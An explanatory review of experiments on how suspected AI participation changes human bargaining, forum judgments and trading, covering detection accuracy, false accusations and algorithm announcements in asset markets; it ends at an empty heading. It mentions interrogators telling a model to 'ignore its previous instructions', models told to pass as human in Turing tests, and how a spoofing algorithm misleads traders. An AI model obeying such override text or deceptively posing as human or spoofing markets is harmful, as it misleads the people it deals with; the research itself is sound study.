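# How Suspected AI Participation Changes Human Behavior in Markets, Forums and Negotiations

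## What a mixed institution is and how experiments isolate belief from presence

A person who sells a hundred shares on a modern stock exchange sees a price, a quantity and a confirmation, but never learns whether the buyer was a person or a computer program. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, describe this as normal in today's markets, and cite a 2011 estimate that programs were involved in up to 70% of the trading volume on the major European and American share markets. The estimate is old, but sellers still can't tell who is buying, and people who post in forums or bargain by text can now be just as unsure whether they are dealing with a person or a program.

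A *mixed institution* is any market, forum, negotiation or other rule-governed setting in which humans and AI agents both take part. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent broadly, as an autonomous system that takes in its surroundings and pursues goals. The agents relevant here trade, post or make offers. An agent that decides for a person who receives the payoff is a *delegate*. The *counterpart* is the other party in an exchange, human or machine. *Suspicion* is a belief, short of certainty, that the counterpart is AI or that some of the participants are. Researchers can study suspicion separately from the presence of AI because people can suspect AI when none is present, and AI can take part without anyone suspecting it.

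### Why participants can seldom check

A participant in 2026 often has only an action, such as a bid or an offer of four points out of ten, from which to judge whether the other side is a person or an AI. People make such offers too. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, showed 647 raters pairs of decisions, one from a person and one from an early version of ChatGPT. In four of five games, the raters did no better than guessing. They identified the program more often when they saw written explanations, because it tended to discuss expected payoffs in a technical style, but the study tested only that one early model.

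Style and timing are now weak clues to whether a participant is an AI. For *Who are you?* (2026), researchers built a program to imitate one particular person in chat and gave it signals of that person's identity and relevant past messages. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, trained their bidding agents on human response times as well as human bids, so that the agents' speed would not reveal that they were machines.

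Proof that a real person holds the account does not show that the person made the decision, since they may have passed it to a machine. When participants in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues could delegate to ChatGPT without their partner's knowledge, they delegated 41% of their decisions.

### The belief effect and the presence effect

Suppose a trading venue admits AI agents, announces it, and then sees its human members trade less. The way the agents trade may have driven people off, or the announcement alone may have done so. The *presence effect* is the change in human behavior caused by how the machines actually behave, with people's beliefs held fixed. The *belief effect* is the change caused by what people think or hear about AI participation, with actual participation held fixed. Ferraz and Houf call these the opponent effect and the information effect.

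A little notation helps. Let Y(b, c) stand for what people do on average when they believe b about the counterpart and the counterpart is in fact c. The change from an all-human setting to one with openly declared machines then splits in two:

Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, AI)] + [Y(human, AI) − Y(human, human)]

The first bracket is the belief effect, because a machine is present in both terms and only the belief differs. The second is the presence effect. The two can have opposite signs, in which case the total is a poor guide to either. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes a repeated cooperation game in which a learning program drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but telling people that it was a program eliminated the advantage. A comparison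 of only declared machines with declared humans would have missed that advantage.

Presence effects and belief effects call for different remedies. A presence effect comes from a particular system, so the remedy is to build that system differently, and the next system may not have the problem. Re-engineering may not remove a belief effect, because it comes from how the system is described, which is chosen by whoever runs the institution. The European Union's AI Act requires *disclosure*, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. As Ferraz and Houf point out, it leaves open what else people should be told about that system.

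### Four games

Much of the evidence on bargaining and cooperation comes from a few short games. Dvorak and colleagues used the payoffs below, which are in points that the experimenters later exchanged for money.

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 points. If the responder accepts an offer of 3, the proposer keeps 7; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about points would accept any positive offer, so a refusal shows how many points someone will give up to reject a bad split.

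In the **trust game**, both players start with 5 points, and the sender may pass 2 of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the 2 points to 6, and the trustee can return any number of those 6 to the sender. If the trustee returns 3, the sender finishes with 6 and the trustee with 8, which is more than either started with. If the trustee returns nothing, the sender is left with 3.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

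The **stag hunt** offers the same choices with different payoffs. Two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 4 each, and when the choices differ, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 5. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator but much worse than defecting against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 1 + 7p on average and defecting yields 4 + p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half.

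These differences matter for interpreting the results, because believing that the counterpart is an AI can change both what people expect it to do and how much they care what it gets. A stag hunt choice depends heavily on expectations. A trustee deciding how much to return no longer has to predict what the counterpart will do, so a smaller return to a machine suggests less concern for the counterpart.

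People may also be less generous to a program simply because nobody receives the money it wins. Dvorak and colleagues dealt with this problem by having ChatGPT decide for a real participant, who received the payoff. Farjam and Kirchkamp likewise told their traders that any program's earnings would go to a human who sat out the trading.

### Three ways to separate the effects

The most direct way to hold presence fixed is to use no machines at all. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analyzed 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three and saw each opponent labeled "Human" or "AI". Players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round in mixed groups. Because humans made every decision and the experimenters assigned the labels, machine behavior cannot explain the gap. Similar staging is common. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A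 systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, gathered 162 studies that compared reactions to humans and to agents of matched performance. In some of them a hidden human operated the "machine", and in others an algorithm played the "human".

False labels work only on people who believe them. After the last round, 204 of the 2,227 participants who answered the question (9.2%) told Godazgar and colleagues that they had doubted the AI labels. That is reassuringly low, though asking at the end may itself create doubts or fail to reveal them. The more serious harm is to other researchers. Experimental economists have a strong norm against making false statements to participants. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, would like the norm relaxed, but he still considers the effect on later studies the best argument for keeping it. He describes an experiment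 in which Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants and told them so afterwards. Fewer of the deceived participants came back for a later study, and many of those who did played differently.

Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, adds that workers on online platforms take part in many studies and must have read many debriefings that admit to deception. This is a particular problem for research on suspicion, because participants learn from each debriefing that a counterpart's label may be false, and the next study then measures beliefs that the last one helped to form.

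Farjam and Kirchkamp used a third group to avoid lying to participants. They randomly assigned 216 people to markets of six traders, in three conditions with 72 people each. Group A traded only with humans and knew it. Group B also traded only with humans, and group C traded in markets with a program, but members of B and C were told only that they were in one of those two groups. Including group C made it truthful to tell group B that a program might be present. The main comparison is between A and B, whose markets were all human and differed only in what the traders were told.

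This design uses a third of the sample to make the statement that a program might be trading true, and it gives the experimenters less control over how participants interpret that statement. Random assignment set the chance of a program at one half, but participants may have assumed a different figure. After two full periods of trading, 13 of the 72 people in group B guessed that a program had been active, which Farjam and Kirchkamp took as a sign that the uncertainty had been real. All the traders saw the same word cloud, drawn from earlier participants' expectations of a trading program, so the experiment measures a reaction to the kind of program those participants imagined. Comparing groups A and B does not measure the presence effect.

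Measuring both effects takes a crossed design, which varies the description and the actual counterpart independently. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues filled every cell, with 698 participants:

| | Faced a human | Faced a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Told "human" | 170 | 160 |
| Told "bot" | 180 | 188 |

Comparing cells down a column shows the effect of belief, and comparing them across a row shows the effect of presence. The drawback is that about half the participants heard something false.

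Another difficulty is that the program learned as it played, so the counterpart was not strictly fixed. When people knew it was a bot, they defected more, which lowered its expected payoff further and made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Over fifty rounds, the label therefore changed the program's behavior as well as the human's. The same could happen with people under false labels, who may become less cooperative after a few low offers without knowing why they receive them. Early rounds isolate the effect of belief better because the counterpart has had less time to adapt.

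Ferraz and Houf used agents that do not learn, and crossed nine descriptions with three opponents without telling anyone a falsehood. Honesty leaves gaps, because nobody whom they told "a human" could face a machine: ten of the 27 combinations are empty. They fill in the missing comparisons with a regression,

Y = α + β·(actual opponent) + γ·(opponents described as possible) + error,

in which β captures the presence effect and γ the belief effect. This works because each kind of opponent appears under several descriptions. It also assumes that a description has the same effect whichever opponent stands behind it, and a table with gaps can test that only in part. A further weakness is that each description ran in its own session or sessions, on different dates in February and March 2026, so differences between sessions could pass for effects of the wording.

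### Knowing and suspecting

Suspecting that another player is an AI differs from knowing it, and people's reactions need not be proportional to their suspicion. In a stag hunt, suppose a player cooperates only if the other player is at least 50% likely to do so, and expects humans to cooperate 80% of the time and AI agents 30%. The player defects against a known AI. With a 40% suspicion that the other player is an AI, the expected rate of cooperation is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, so the player cooperates, just as with a known human. The player switches to defecting once the suspicion passes 60%.

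The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues offers a rough test of whether suspecting AI involvement has a weaker version of the effect of knowing about it. They scored how much people's choices across the games added to payoffs. The score was 0.71 when people knew that a human had kept the decision and 0.63 when they knew that the human had delegated it to ChatGPT. If the score for an unknown partner were an average of these two, weighted by the actual delegation rate of 41%, it would be near 0.68. It was 0.71, although participants expected plenty of delegation. The test is rough because different people faced the open and hidden conditions, and nobody stated how likely they thought delegation was. Still, the result fits the researchers' interpretation that people in doubt behave as if they faced a human. One possible reason is that playing harshly on a mistaken suspicion would hurt a real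 person.

Results about people who think they know whether an AI is present are therefore not interchangeable with results about people who only think one might be. Godazgar and colleagues showed their players a definite label, so their finding concerns the first group. Farjam and Kirchkamp's finding concerns the second. Ferraz and Houf gave some people a certain description and told others that either of two descriptions was equally likely. Their main estimates pool the certain and uncertain descriptions, so "a human" and "a human or an AI" both count as naming a human.

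Some experiments use a *hidden-identity condition*, in which participants do not learn which counterparts are human and which are AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), researchers placed AI teammates in ten-minute text discussions without telling participants that AI might be present. Economists accept this kind of omission more readily than a false label. In *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021) describe a consensus against giving false information and a gray area around leaving information out.

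People who are told nothing about their counterpart are not free of suspicion, and even those truthfully told that it is human may not be. Ferraz and Houf told some participants, truthfully and with certainty, that they would face a human in an auction, yet 61.4% of them guessed afterward that they had faced an AI. In Godazgar and colleagues' study, fewer than one in ten players who were falsely told they faced an AI admitted to having doubted it. Ferraz and Houf paid for correct guesses, while Godazgar and colleagues asked about past doubts, so the questions differ, but people in these two studies seem to have found it easier to believe they faced an AI than a human.

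## How people come to suspect AI and how often they are wrong

Someone who wonders whether a post came from an AI starts with a rough idea of how common AI is where it was posted, then considers the post's style, timing and opinion. People make mistakes about both, and the mistakes compound. A reader who thinks that half of all accounts are machines needs little more evidence to decide that a particular account is one.

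### How much AI people think there is

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked 964 people what percentage of social media accounts were social bots, meaning accounts controlled at least partly by software. The average answer was 31.9%. The researchers conclude that people overestimate the share, citing Twitter's own figure of 5% for false or spam accounts, Elon Musk's claim of 20%, and an academic estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were automated in 2017. They may well be right, but the comparison is loose because those figures count different things and cover only Twitter, while the question covered all social media.

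Estimates in recent polls are higher. When Talker Research polled 1,200 American adults in April 2026, the average respondent believed that 55% of their online interactions were with AI. In a 2025 Talker Research poll, respondents thought that half the news stories they came across online had some element of AI. WordPress VIP, which sells website services, and World, which sells a way to prove that a user is human, paid for the polls, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answers. The questions also differ from the one Yan and colleagues asked, so the difference between 32% and 55% does not establish a trend. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026) asked 1,000 adults how often they see AI on social media, and 20% answered "always".

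People suspect AI partly because they have been fooled by it before. In British polling for Public First's *Is the internet starting to feel less human?*, 68% of adults said they had mistaken AI content for something real or human and later found out. People probably seldom learn that something they dismissed as AI was a person's work, because they have usually stopped paying attention to it, so experience will tend to make them more suspicious even if they make both mistakes equally often.

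News reports also lead people to suspect AI. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) mentions an analysis claiming that one in five randomly selected Kindle e-books contained more than 25% AI-generated text. A reader who believes this has good reason to suspect e-books in general, but the figure doesn't help them tell which ones contain that much AI text.

People's estimates of the AI share also change easily. Yan and colleagues had participants label 20 Twitter profiles as human or bot, without telling them whether they were right, and then asked them again how common bots are. The average estimate rose from 31.9% to 37.8%. Half of the profiles were bots, but the researchers had chosen that proportion, so it wasn't evidence of how common bots are on social media at large. The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking the same question twice.

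### Telling AI text from human text

The best-known older result comes from Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that 4,600 participants in their six experiments judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions, and were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

Newer studies also mostly find that people struggle to tell AI text from human text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, whose ratings of human and machine texts overlapped almost completely. Text from small open models with 7 billion parameters was as hard to identify as text from the much larger GPT-4o. Specialists do slightly better on material from their own field. A 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke, included in the systematic review in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), gave 63 university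 lecturers excerpts resembling German academic writing. The lecturers recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI.

People often mistake AI for a human even when they can ask it questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 people took turns as interrogators, each texting with a human and a machine at once for five minutes and then choosing which was the human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time when it had only a minimal instruction to seem human. In a second experiment, with 205 people and fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the slangy persona in 59% of games.

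In this design, every mistake is also a *false accusation*, which means treating a human participant or their work as AI. An interrogator who picks GPT-4.5 as the human has judged the real person to be the machine. The real people were trying to be recognized as human, but against GPT-4.5 they failed nearly three times out of four.

By contrast, *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) reports a version of the test with no time limit, in which only one participant misidentified the language model. More time may help, but interrogators in the later experiment by Jones and Bergen still did poorly with three times as long. The model and its instructions probably matter more. Jones and Bergen's interrogators correctly identified GPT-4o, an older model given no persona, in 79% of games.

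Stakes might also affect how well people detect AI, since people may try harder when they have something to lose. Dvorak and colleagues paid raters for correct answers, and the raters still struggled to pick out ChatGPT's decisions in economic games. Nobody has shown that paid raters also struggle with long conversations.

### The cues people use

People who cannot tell AI writing from human writing still give reasons for their judgments. Jakesch and colleagues found that readers follow intuitive but flawed rules, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author (recounted in *LLM or Human?*, 2026). Language models also use these pronouns freely.

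Wordiness, by contrast, can make readers suspect AI. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) ran three experiments for *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, in which 940 Americans read press releases supposedly by freelance writers. Humans had written all of them. In half, the researchers made three sentences wordier and replaced common words with rarer ones, so that "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". Participants thought AI had probably or definitely written the text in 35% to 42% of cases, depending on the experiment and on who the writer appeared to be. They had read beforehand that the freelancers might have used AI, which surely raised these figures. The wordy style clearly increased suspicion in two of the experiments. In the first, it increased suspicion mainly when the writer appeared to be a man.

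Suspicion depended somewhat on who the writer appeared to be, but not consistently. Participants suspected men more often than women (42% against 35%), and writers with East Asian names and photos more often than white Americans (also 42% against 35%). The second gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for writing style. Participants suspected Black and white writers about equally often.

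In Jones and Bergen's study of live conversations, interrogators most often explained their verdicts by linguistic style, such as a typo, or by the flow of the exchange. Many cited only a feeling. Their most common approach was small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. That makes sense for experiences such as falling in love, since models are trained on a great deal of writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

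Interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to be human in 23% of the five-minute games, about as often as they did GPT-4o. Some thought it was too rude to be an AI. People compare a counterpart with their idea of an AI, so a machine that is bad in an unexpected way can pass as human. By the same logic, a polite and well-informed person can be mistaken for an AI.

Fewer studies have examined speed and regularity as cues. Jones and Bergen delayed each machine message according to its length, evidently because they expected instant replies to reveal the machine. Their results therefore cannot show how much people rely on speed. Regularity does make people suspicious of social media profiles that look highly automated, but how much they mind depends on whether they agree with the account.

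### Suspecting the other side

*Don't Agree?* (Vierjahn, 2021) describes three online surveys by social psychologists at the University of Duisburg-Essen. About 600 Americans looked at Twitter profiles that strongly favored the Republicans or the Democrats and looked automated to varying degrees. Participants tolerated an automated look more readily in accounts that shared their politics and grew suspicious of accounts from the other side. When they could use bot-detection software, they mostly used it to confirm an opinion they had already formed.

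Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. The evidence from the first studies is weaker than their fame suggests. In one of them, *Disagree?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2021), 151 people judged 24 accounts, and the effect appeared only in a subgroup of Twitter users. A larger study, *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025), has since supported the general idea. In its experiment, 619 people sorted human and bot profiles, and their partisan leanings explained systematic errors. In its companion survey, 452 Twitter users tended to attribute the dangers of bots to their political opponents.

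That survey suggests a less emotional explanation for the errors. Someone who believes that the other party runs most of the bots has reason to flag more of that party's accounts. The belief may itself be wishful, but it could also come from what people have read, in which case better information might correct it. These experiments cannot show how much of the bias is wishful thinking and how much is mistaken belief about who uses bots.

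People who publicly accuse someone of being a bot may not believe it, because the accusation is also an insult. *You are a Bot!* (2023) cites the researcher Halperin's argument that talk of automated accounts gives people a new way to attack opponents.

All of this evidence concerns Twitter bots, most of them simpler than a current language model. In *Can Humans Tell?*, the nearest study of language models, political orientation did not predict how accurately people judged the source of news texts. But overall accuracy can hide partisan bias, because a Democrat who flags too many Republican texts and too few Democratic ones can be as accurate as an unbiased reader. A proper replication would vary the politics of both machine-written and human-written texts and compare who flags which. Until someone runs it, the safer guess is that the bias carries over to language models, because Wischnewski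 and colleagues expected partisanship to matter most when an account is ambiguous, and good language models make more accounts ambiguous.

### What a flag is worth

How often readers' accusations are right depends on both the readers' accuracy and how much AI there is. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posters, 10% of whom are AI, and a reader flags 70% of the AI posters and 30% of the humans. These rates are illustrative, but some real ones are close.

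The reader flags 70 of the 100 AI posters and 270 of the 900 humans. That makes 340 flags, of which 70 are correct, or about 21%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

P(AI | flagged) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21

If a reader correctly identifies 70% of AI posters and 70% of human posters, the share of accusations that are correct depends on how many posters are AI. Among 1,000 posters, 100 of them AI, the reader flags 70 machines and 270 humans. About four out of five accusations fall on humans, even though the reader does much better than chance. If half the posters are AI, the same reader flags 350 machines and 150 humans, and 70% of the flags are correct.

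Measured detection rates can go into the same formula. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether images and videos are real. Some submitters already know the answer and post the item as a test. A program summarizes the community's opinion after twelve hours, before members learn the answer. The community was right on 72% of 285 test posts. It flagged 95 of the 119 AI items as AI, but also 55 of the 166 real ones.

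| Who judges | AI items flagged | Human or real items flagged | Flags correct if 10% are AI | Flags correct if 50% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative reader | 70% | 30% | 21% | 70% |
| 63 lecturers, academic text | 57% | 36% | 15% | 61% |
| r/RealOrAI, images and video | 80% | 33% | 21% | 71% |

The last two columns are calculations, and they assume that the detection rates stay the same when the share of AI changes.

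In the illustrative forum, a human poster has a 30% chance of being flagged, whatever the share of AI posters. But the smaller that share is, the less an accusation should convince anyone else. If 10% of posters are AI and a reader catches 70% of them, most of the reader's flags will be right only if the reader flags fewer than about 8% of the humans, and none of the judges in the table comes close to that.

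Accusers who overestimate the share of accounts that are AI become overconfident. Suppose 10% of accounts are AI, but an accuser assumes 32%, roughly the average answer that Yan and colleagues got. The accuser will then think that 52% of the flags are correct, when only 21% are.

Agreement between readers adds only limited evidence that a post is AI-written. If two readers with the illustrative rates made their mistakes independently, a post flagged by both would have a 38% chance of being AI-written, up from 21% with one flag. But readers are misled by the same cues. A person with a wordy style will seem like a machine to both, so the second flag adds little.

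Being suspected of using AI may harm a writer. In a study by Kadoma and colleagues, participants rated their likelihood of hiring a writer at around 75 out of 100 when they suspected AI least and at about 40 when they suspected it most, although humans wrote all the texts. The same people rated both their suspicion and their likelihood of hiring, however, so part of the gap could arise because readers suspect AI when they dislike a text.

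### Whether experience or warnings help

Some people are very good at spotting AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes five such users who judged 300 articles. Their majority vote was nearly perfect, and it identified every AI article in the hardest test, which used text OpenAI's o1-Pro had generated to look human. Their most common clue was vocabulary, such as the words "vibrant" and "crucial".

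Yet Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who would identify the AI. Both results can be true because the five experts read whole articles, while the interrogators read messages of at most 300 characters from a model told to write like a slangy teenager, which removes the vocabulary the experts relied on. The experts also write with these tools, and combining their votes removes individual errors. Their success shows that some people can detect AI in long text, but an ordinary forum member can't count on doing so with a two-line comment.

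Short training has helped less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that accuracy after training was only about 55% in a study that used GPT-3, a much older model. Training does help people detect synthetic faces. Elmas cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which three kinds of instruction all improved detection.

Practice can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Members of r/RealOrAI get more feedback than most people because they see the answers to many of their test posts. Over the year that Elmas studied, the odds that they would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. They seem to have become better at catching AI items at a similar pace, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This pattern occurs when people require less evidence before calling something AI. Members may still have gained skill that better image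 generators canceled out, and the membership changed as the community grew.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports a 2021 finding by Köbis and Mossink that telling people a text might be by an AI lowered their trust in the content but did not significantly improve detection. Tiredness also increases suspicion. After about 30 items, the participants in *Can Humans Tell?* became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake". In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, people generally lost confidence in their ability to spot bots after the labeling task, and those whose confidence grew tended to do slightly worse.

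A laboratory test can easily miss the damage that extra suspicion does. Suppose a warning leads the illustrative reader to flag 80% of AI posters instead of 70%, and 40% of humans instead of 30%. In a test where half the items are AI, accuracy is 70% both before and after the warning. In the forum where 10% of the posters are AI, accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. For every 1,000 posters there, the reader catches 10 more AI posters and falsely accuses 90 more people.

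## Trading in asset markets where algorithms may be present

Unlike forum readers, who usually suspect a particular post of being AI-written, traders on an exchange seldom suspect a particular counterpart, because orders are anonymous. They have to judge whether algorithms are in the market and how those algorithms will affect prices. Laboratory experiments on how that judgment changes trading have produced conflicting results. Announcing an algorithm brought prices closer to the asset's value in two experiments, made people's first price forecasts worse in a third, and had no clear effect in a fourth.

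### Why prices bubble when everyone knows the value

Farjam and Kirchkamp used a market design that the economists Smith, Suchanek and Williams published in 1988. Six traders each start with 4 shares and 720 units of experimental money, and they trade by computer for 15 rounds of one minute. At the end of each round, every share pays its owner a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 units, all equally likely, so the average dividend is 24. After the last dividend the shares are worth nothing. The *fundamental value* of a share is what it will still pay out on average, which in round t is

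V(t) = 24 × (16 − t)

That gives a value of 360 in round 1, 336 in round 2 and 24 in round 15. Farjam and Kirchkamp gave their traders a printed table of these values, so nobody had to calculate them, and asked control questions to make sure the traders understood the market.

Prices in such markets still tend to bubble. They usually start below the fundamental value, rise far above it, and crash toward the end. At their peak, they often exceed what a share would earn if it paid the top dividend every time. Confusion may explain some of this, but a trader who understands the value can also have a reason to overpay. In round 8 a share is worth 192, but buying it for 250 is profitable if somebody will pay 280 for it a minute later. The buyer only has to believe that another trader is confused about the value or hopes to resell to someone who is.

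An experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014), which Farjam and Kirchkamp recount, supports this explanation. All the participants answered many questions about how the market works. Some were also reminded that the other traders had to answer the same questions, and their markets had smaller bubbles and less trading. The reminder gave traders more reason to believe that the others understood the shares too, but no new information about the shares themselves. If a belief about human traders can shrink a bubble, the belief that one of the traders is a program might do so as well.

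### Trading when an algorithm is possible

Farjam and Kirchkamp compared 12 all-human markets in which traders could rule out an algorithm with 12 in which they could not. Both groups had seen the word cloud about trading algorithms. The researchers estimated the average course of mispricing, the gap between price and value, over the 15 rounds and how much each condition scaled it. Mispricing was about 1.05 times the average when traders could rule out an algorithm and about 0.75 times when they could not, a reduction of roughly 28%. Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that the possibility of an algorithm truly reduces mispricing at 20,000 to 1.

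Those odds look too strong for 12 markets per condition. The statistical model allows for prices being higher or lower throughout one market than in another, but not for one group of six happening to produce a bigger bubble than another. It therefore counts many trades inside a single large bubble almost as separate pieces of evidence. The effect may well be real, but the odds would be much weaker if the model accounted for these chance differences between groups.

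The other results are weak. When an algorithm might have been present, prices changed by about 5 units less from one trade to the next, and the time between trades was about 4 seconds shorter. The 95% intervals for both estimates include zero, and the odds are only about 7 to 1 that price changes were smaller and 3 to 1 that trading was faster.

After two markets, only 13 of the 72 people who could not rule out an algorithm guessed that one had been active. If more of them had expected one at the start, and that belief caused the smaller bubbles, the effect should have weakened in the second market. The published estimate combines the two markets, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

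### Three experiments with other results

*Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, a survey by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, describes an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) in a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a still unknown outcome. Five contracts together formed a bundle with a known value. When the five prices did not add up to that value, a program could buy on one side and sell on the other for a riskless profit (*arbitrage*). One group traded without the program, another traded with it but was not told about it, and a third traded with it and knew.

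The unannounced program slowed the movement of prices toward fundamental values (a presence effect), while announcing the same program brought prices closer to those values (a belief effect in the opposite direction). Grossklags and Schmidt attribute the slowdown to the program taking trading opportunities away from people, so that fewer trades took place and prices reflected less of what people knew. People who knew about the program bid more cautiously and closer to fundamental values. Farjam and Kirchkamp object that only the group with the announced program learned anything about trading algorithms. That group may have traded better because the instructions made them think about how a calculating trader behaves, whether or not they believed one was present.

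In *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018) told some traders that they might meet a *market maker*, a program that constantly offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, which makes it easier for everyone else to trade. They told others that they might meet a program that practices *spoofing*, which the United States outlawed in 2010. A spoofer misleads other traders by placing a large order that it does not intend to carry out. Suppose a share trades at 100 and the spoofer wants to sell 50 shares. It posts an order to buy 1,000 at 99. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to 102. The spoofer then sells its 50 shares at 102 and cancels the large order.

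No algorithm took part in any of these markets, but the working paper reports that traders who expected one made first forecasts further from the fundamental value, forecast more volatile prices, and placed their first orders later. The published version, *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?* (Jacob-Leal and Hanaki, 2024), also reports that expecting spoofers can at first keep prices from converging on the fundamental value. It links the worse first forecasts especially to expecting a market maker, which also changed how people traded over time and how much past prices influenced their orders.

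The change between versions matters because other researchers have relied on the earlier one. Bao and colleagues summarize the earlier version as showing no announcement effect on prices, though they also write that prices deviated more from the fundamental value when traders expected an algorithm. *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023) cites it as agreeing with its own finding of no effect.

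In the experiment, groups of up to nine traders bought and sold two related shares in a ten-period market, which each group completed three times. In eight of the all-human sessions, the instructions stated that "a computerized trading algorithm may participate in the market" and that participants would learn neither its strategy nor whether it had acted. In another eight sessions, the instructions did not mention algorithms. The average gap between price and fundamental value was 32% of the shares' average value with the announcement and 43% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

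| Experiment | What traders heard about the algorithm | Was it there? | Effect of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossklags and Schmidt | It is trading | Yes | Prices closer to value |
| Farjam and Kirchkamp | It may trade, in the way earlier participants imagined | No | Mispricing about 28% smaller |
| Jacob-Leal and Hanaki | It may trade, as a spoofer or as a market maker | No | First forecasts worse; slower convergence at first if traders expected spoofing |
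| Angerer and colleagues | It may trade, by a secret strategy | No | No significant difference |

### Why the results differ

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. In the experiment by Angerer and colleagues, mispricing was about 25% smaller with the announcement, close to the 28% that Farjam and Kirchkamp found. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but an experiment with sixteen sessions could easily miss an effect of that size. Prices in Angerer and colleagues' markets were also below the fundamental value on average, so there was little overpricing for the announcement to reduce. Prices may have been low because traders could sell shares they did not own, although the researchers tested for this and found no sign of it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Farjam and Kirchkamp's result.

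Jacob Leal and Hanaki's results are harder to reconcile with the others, and the most obvious explanation is what traders were told about the algorithm's strategy. Farjam and Kirchkamp's participants imagined the kind of program that people like them expected. Participants who read about spoofing imagined one that would take advantage of them, and their prices converged more slowly at first. Ferraz and Houf's finding that two descriptions of an AI had opposite effects in an auction also suggests that the description matters. But expecting a market maker, which is harmless, still made first forecasts worse. Perhaps participants who read about an unfamiliar strategy could not work out how it would affect prices and became less sure of their forecasts.

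Bao and colleagues suggest that the form of the announcement also matters, since a word cloud may affect people differently from a paragraph about strategy. Farjam and Kirchkamp acknowledge that their word cloud might have hinted at how they wanted people to trade. The traders who knew they were all human had seen the same cloud, so the cloud alone cannot explain the smaller bubbles, but it could still have had more influence on people who thought an algorithm was present. In the other two experiments without a real algorithm, the comparison groups heard nothing about algorithms, so the results combine the effect of thinking about algorithms with the effect of expecting one in the market.

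Another possible reason is that the participants differed. Farjam and Kirchkamp recruited only men, mostly students in the German city of Jena, to reduce the variation between traders. In Angerer and colleagues' English sessions without an algorithm, about 58% of participants were women. People with more experience of algorithms might also react differently to being told that one may be trading. None of these experiments gave the same announcement to two different groups, so this explanation remains a guess.

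A fair test would present one announcement in several forms, in a market that reliably produces bubbles, with enough sessions to detect a 25% change. Until such a test is run, Farjam and Kirchkamp's suggestion that policymakers could reduce bubbles by stressing to traders that algorithms are in their market is premature. They also assume that this would be new information to traders, but Bao and colleagues point out that anyone trading in a financial market today should already expect to trade with algorithms.

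### How expecting an algorithm could change trading

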